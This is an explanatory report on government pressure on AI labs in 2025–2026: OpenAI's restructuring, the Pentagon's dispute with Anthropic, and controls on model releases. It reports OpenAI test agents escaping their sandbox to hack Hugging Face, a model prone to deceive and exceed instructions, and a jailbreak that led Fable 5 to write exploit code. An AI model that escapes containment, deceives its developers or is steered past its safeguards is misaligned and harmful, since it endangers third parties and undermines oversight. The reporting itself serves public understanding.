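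The clearest evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. The dates of these delays are not public, so some may predate the agreements.

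Two months later the committee faced a much harder problem when experimental OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required".

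The committee's power to halt a release did not help here, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded stronger isolation if it had known about the warning signs. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the foundation and the corporation on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, but it had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over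 alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab has identified. This objection has some merit, because models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

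Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, so he could have sued without the memorandum. He also needed a subpoena, which suggests that his office had not learned what it wanted to know from the regular meetings. He is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger sums, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

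### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes in its headline that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

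The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI decided to give up the release the day before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI's willingness to do this despite the harm to its business is good evidence of real caution.

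No public evidence ties the decision to scrap Astra 6.1 to the Safety and Security Committee. The fullest account, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), treats the decision as OpenAI's own and does not mention the committee. The committee's right of approval makes its involvement plausible, but the failed tests are enough to explain the decision. State pressure may also have contributed, since Bonta had announced his investigation earlier that month and OpenAI had reason to look careful. Jackson credits the company but objects that no private firm should make such a choice alone, because it loses business by waiting and its rivals may not wait.

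### Overlapping boards and weak enforcement

Critics mainly object that the foundation and the corporation have nearly the same board. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website. These directors must ignore profit when they decide about safety but consider it in other decisions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

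Kolter's testimony partly answers Weissman, since a committee that delays models does constrain the company. The agreements also require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, and require at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met the second requirement about six weeks early, when Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board and the committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted only a compliant committee would be unlikely to appoint him, though the appointment came during an uproar over the Hugging Face attack and may have been partly for show.

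A more practical weakness is that the committee lacks staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation. A few directors cannot follow hundreds of experiments themselves, so they depend on the managers they supervise to tell them what has gone wrong.

The attorneys general had the most leverage before they agreed not to object. Now they can meet managers, receive notices and sue, but they can no longer hold up the restructuring. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, and the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has published a coalition's call for Bonta to revisit the agreement before it does. Critics who regard the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's mission still accept that the concessions achieved something. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025)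 called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

### How California's SB 53 differs

The agreements apply to OpenAI only because a charity controls it, which is not true of any other leading American lab. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, binds all large developers, whether or not they want something from the state. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They must follow their published safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against employees who raise concerns. The law sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the memorandum specifies none. But it gives nobody the power to halt a release, and legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits.

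Developers have a reason to promise less in their own frameworks if they can be fined for breaking them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and European rules, which Not For Private Gain considers narrower and weaker than OpenAI's existing one. OpenAI has nevertheless changed its position on state regulation. OpenAI (2025) urged California in August 2025 to steer developers towards national testing bodies, but after the Hugging Face attack the company asked the governor for stronger rules under SB 53, including independent audits.

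In the restructuring, Bonta and Jennings relied on formal leverage, which came from their authority over charities and their power to sue. They wanted the nonprofit to stay in control and safety to come before shareholders' returns. OpenAI gave up its first plan in May 2025, accepted written terms that October and added a second independent director in September 2026.

OpenAI would probably not have chosen to keep the nonprofit in control, since it had just proposed the opposite, although Musk's lawsuit and the critics' petition also pushed it to do so. OpenAI had given the committee the power to stop a release before the restructuring was announced. Bonta's investigation had begun by then, but there is no evidence that he asked OpenAI to do this. State pressure therefore protected existing safety measures more than it created new ones.

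The terms were still in force a year after the review that produced them, but the pressure has not ended, because Bonta is now suing. The planned share sale will be a harder test of the terms. It will bring in shareholders who expect a return, and the directors must ignore their interests whenever safety is at stake.

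## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In early 2026, while two states were holding OpenAI to its safety promises, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lift its last two safety restrictions on military work. When Anthropic refused, the government declared it a supply chain risk, a label no administration had ever applied to an American company.

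### From contract talks to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without complaint about its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public terms, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

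In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

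Amodei wanted the restriction on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could be grave. He wanted the restriction on surveillance because, he argued, AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. For example, an official who may lawfully read one person's public posts could use AI to read and cross-reference everybody's without breaking a promise to obey the law.

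| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with the company |
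| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. It is hard to reconcile treating Anthropic as a danger to the country with treating it as essential.

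Trump posted before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during a six-month phase-out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

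Michael nevertheless kept negotiating. He emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How a supply chain risk designation works

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) stressed the distinction in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

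| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congressional concern in 2010 about attacks through a global technology supply chain | A 2018 law on the security of government purchases |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that source might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | A similar list that also includes the word "manipulate" |
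| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Under Section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and then state in writing that excluding a company is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

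A Section 3252 designation is much narrower than what Hegseth's post described. It keeps a company out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, whether the company sells to the Pentagon directly or through a contractor. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It also conceded that they could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

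The designation under the 2018 law affects more of the Pentagon's work. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts. MeriTalk reports that the designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on those contracts. Some contractors may give up Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than they have to do. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that they consider whether to do so.

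### The government's case

The Pentagon's first argument is that the military cannot depend on a tool whose maker might interfere with it. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if it thought the military had violated one of its limits. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction.

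Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to that use.

The government could point to one malfunction in which a developer's safeguards blocked legitimate government work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody showed any malice.

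The evidence did not support the government's claim that Anthropic might commit sabotage during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what users type. The government offered nothing to contradict this and stopped relying on the claim in the California case.

The argument is stronger when limited to future models. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and so shapes how it behaves, and the Pentagon will want the next one. The Pentagon tests every model before using it, but a test can miss a hidden flaw. However, the same risk applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, which left it arguing that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

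The Pentagon's second argument is about democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). But he thinks a court should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The argument about democracy is a serious one, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no vote on who runs Anthropic.

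The Pentagon also said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to use autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon, and the dispute was mainly about who had the final say over military use.

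Both arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from another supplier. MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026) quotes a filing by government lawyers that Anthropic "has no right to contract with the Department". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But neither argument gives a civilian agency a reason to stop using Claude too. Judge Rita Lin, in her March 2026 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which Trump's order would have barred from using Claude to design its website.

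### Why two courts reached different results

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Techdirt reports that she granted a permanent injunction and set the designation aside. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied Section 3252. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

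Lin drew her evidence of retaliation largely from the government's own documents. Michael's memo states that the risk grew when Anthropic began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for two years, and nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic despite portraying it as a potential saboteur. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin also cited *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's ruling on official coercion, to reject the idea that a dispute over business terms cannot involve speech.

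The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court rejected Anthropic's challenge, two to one.

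The rulings differ mostly because the laws are worded differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that a supplier that trains a model to behave in certain ways "manipulates" it, even with noble intentions, and might deny the Pentagon some function. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not resolve the majority's concern, because the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, which requires an adversary.

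The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin thought advance notice would have let Anthropic clear up a basic misunderstanding of its technology. The D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed justified hearing from the company afterwards. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and declined on 3 June to reverse its decision.

The two courts disagree most sharply about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI. Lin held that the refusal alone would not have led to the measures before her. Michael's memo supports both readings, since he wrote that the risk rose first when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when it went to the press. The courts were also reviewing different acts, and Lin's case included the president's and Hegseth's posts. Most likely,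 Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon business over the refusal alone, and its public criticism explains why the punishment was so broad and so heavily publicized.

The D.C. Circuit's account is more troubling for AI safety than Lin's, because under it a lab's refusal to remove a restriction can itself make the lab a security risk, even if its motives are good. Under Lin's account, a lab can keep the restriction and sue if officials punish it for speaking out.

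Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat.

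On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands, while Lin's ruling protects the company's business with civilian agencies.

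### Whether Anthropic kept its restrictions

Anthropic gave up a contract rather than remove either restriction. But during the talks, before anyone threatened it, the company had already agreed to drop most of its other limits on Pentagon use, perhaps simply to win more government business. The Pentagon's demand therefore probably loosened Anthropic's terms somewhat, and it failed only on the two points the company considered essential.

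Those two restrictions also offered weaker protection than one might assume from the dispute over them. They were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so they worked only if officials kept their word. Once the Pentagon replaces Claude, the restrictions will no longer limit what the Pentagon does, and the terms its other suppliers accepted will matter more.

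### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, including Anthropic's rivals. At the February meeting, he told Amodei that other companies had never raised such concerns. By then, xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and it announced no restrictions of its own.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. As further safeguards, OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, keep control of its safety classifiers, and involve security-cleared staff.

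Critics noticed that OpenAI's limit on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Within days OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had looked rushed. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, and OpenAI's approach is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a classifier can block a request. But OpenAI's contractual limits are weaker where they depend on rules that the Pentagon writes.

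Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". According to press accounts, the agreement describes the AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. It also reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If so, Google conceded more than OpenAI did, because the government can ask it to loosen safeguards that might prevent harmful uses.

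These companies might have accepted such terms without seeing what happened to Anthropic. The contracts are valuable, and xAI agreed before Anthropic was punished. Publicity may have helped, since OpenAI strengthened its wording after the dispute provoked an outcry. But any supplier that negotiated after 27 February knew it could be punished for refusing. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the measures threatened to chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

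### The revised Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks from its models. The timing led some observers to suspect that the company was giving way on safety in general.

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The new version of the policy no longer committed Anthropic to do this regardless of what its rivals did. It separated the steps the company would take by itself from those it recommended for the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and report regularly on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of the reports.

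Anthropic justified the decision by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others raced ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections, and that governments had been slow to act. These reasons had little to do with the military, and a person familiar with the decision told reporters that it was unrelated to the Pentagon talks.

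The company's denial is weak evidence, because it would probably say that in any case. The content of the two disputes is better evidence. The Pentagon wanted contract terms on how it could use Claude, and a promise to pause training did not limit that use. Judge Lin describes the emails, the February meeting and Michael's memo in detail, but mentions no demand concerning the policy. Two days after publishing the policy, Anthropic publicly defied Hegseth, which a company trying to appease him would be unlikely to do.

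Pentagon pressure therefore very probably does not explain the revision. Competition and the lack of any federal rule that would have made rivals pause too are better explanations. Washington may have influenced the policy more by declining to regulate the industry than by threatening Anthropic. The timing still matters for judging the company, because it refused to drop two narrow restrictions in the same week that it withdrew a much broader promise.

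### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

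Most of the feared loss depended on Hegseth's ban on all commerce between contractors and Anthropic, which Lin blocked within a month. The government cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as proof that the company had suffered no stigma. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction and so could not show what the ban would have done.

The dispute also won Anthropic support. Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and allies from across the political spectrum backed the company in court, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former military leaders and 149 former judges. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists only one brief supporting the government, from Thayer. This support does not replace a Pentagon contract, but it gave a company that markets itself on safety some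 commercial return for refusing.

Hegseth and Trump asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude for anything lawful, which meant removing the company's last two safety restrictions. They used nearly every kind of state pressure. Hegseth started with a contract demand and a private ultimatum, then he and Trump moved to public threats, a government-wide ban and two formal designations.

Anthropic dropped most of its limits on military use during talks with the Pentagon that began in autumn 2025. On 26 February 2026, it refused to drop the last two. It would have kept those two without any pressure, since they had been in its terms from the beginning, and it might have relaxed some of the others for commercial reasons. xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted broader terms between February and April. They probably wanted the business enough to do so without pressure, though perhaps with firmer limits.

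The pressure continues, so its lasting effects are not yet known. In October, more than seven months after Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic was still in court rather than accepting the clause. The Pentagon had kept the right to exclude a supplier that refuses.

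## US government control of model releases in 2026: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted public access to the newest models from two frontier labs. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved customers for about two weeks. The Pentagon had spent the winter trying to remove safety restrictions from Claude, but Commerce and the White House wanted stronger protection against hackers. The two interventions came two weeks apart and concerned the same danger, so the effects of formal and informal pressure can be compared fairly directly.

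### How executives shortened the government's review period

Technology executives lobbied the president before officials began to pressure the labs. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington with its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so officials drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let security agencies test their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release.

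*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes weeks of argument inside the government. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI, its testing centre, to stay in charge of evaluating models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and the White House chief of staff rebuked him on social media.

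Trump called off the signing on 21 May after a phone call from his former adviser David Sacks. Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order, but he then told Trump that voluntary review would turn into licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make the review compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly made similar calls, though Musk denies influencing the decision. According to Semafor, the campaign succeeded because it appealed to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

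OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to submit for review, both supported the draft. They were already negotiating with officials over their strongest models, so they stood to gain from predictable rules. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies were trying to catch up, and a three-month review could have slowed them down. These commercial motives are plausible, but Musk and Zuckerberg may also have shared Trump's stated worry about losing the lead over China.

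Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after postponing the first. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The revised order cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. The executives therefore seem to have won a much shorter review, but they did not stop it.

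Trump's own supporters also pressed him to go further. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing.

### What the June order set up

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with roughly these steps:

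1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. If it does count, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose those trusted partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

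The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public, so the whole process could take longer than a month. The tests that decide whether a model is covered measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not be covered.

Government testing began before the order. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary and gave the government no power to delay releases. CAISI used this kind of access well before the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, its report on that model's abilities and risks, includes a section on CAISI's cyber evaluation. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or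 the most advanced hacking expertise, which may explain why the order gave the central role to the NSA.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their own systems.

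At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

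The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts differ on how serious this was. The law firm Mayer Brown, relying on public reporting, describes a fear that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known.

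Export controls usually stop a company from sending a product abroad. The Commerce Department often uses is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The department had never used one to keep an AI service from all foreigners.

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points to several weaknesses in these grounds:

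- **The model as a technology:** Export law defines a technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not name any such item. The department had also never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code.
- **Use over the internet:** A customer abroad sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, and the model never leaves the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that this kind of remote access to software is not an export.
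- **Congress:** Lawmakers were considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
- **The countries covered:** The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from anywhere.

The government had a better case on the facts, since a model this good at hacking would plainly interest foreign spies. But that risk would more easily justify a ban on users in certain countries than one that included a Canadian engineer in California. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. The controls ended after 18 days, so a court had little time to examine them.

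On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department allowed Mythos 5 back first, although it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, apparently because officials could approve the organisations using it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day.

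### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company made the repair by training a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic already set its classifiers to block more than they need to. They stop clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, they also stop some requests that are probably innocent. Someone who gets one of these past the classifier has not reached anything harmful, and Anthropic puts every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category. The most serious kind of bypass, a universal jailbreak,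 unlocks a range of dangerous behaviour at once. Anthropic reported that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how much more often, but even a small error rate matters when nearly all requests are harmless. For example, if one in every 10,000 requests used the forbidden technique, a million requests would include 100 bad ones. A classifier that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would stop 99 bad requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

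The company also made four promises to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help with the tests.
- It would tell them quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
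- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic says these promises combined existing work with new proposals. Joint testing, for example, was nearly two years old, while the offer of computing power looks like a larger concession. Breaking the promises carries no legal penalty.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale might have helped in June, when companies and officials had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic would benefit from a scale that gives the Amazon report a low score, but the criteria are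 sensible.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model since before the Anthropic shutdown. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported the request on 25 June. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials cited the model's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason.

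The request was not an order, but Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, The Decoder reports, citing The Information. He spoke to Sam Altman of OpenAI the day before the news broke because he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. Less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that took OpenAI's main competitor off the market, so Altman would have known, without being told, what the department could do.

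OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the government the names of customers and received feedback on them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, saying that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

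CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this wording in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop*: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

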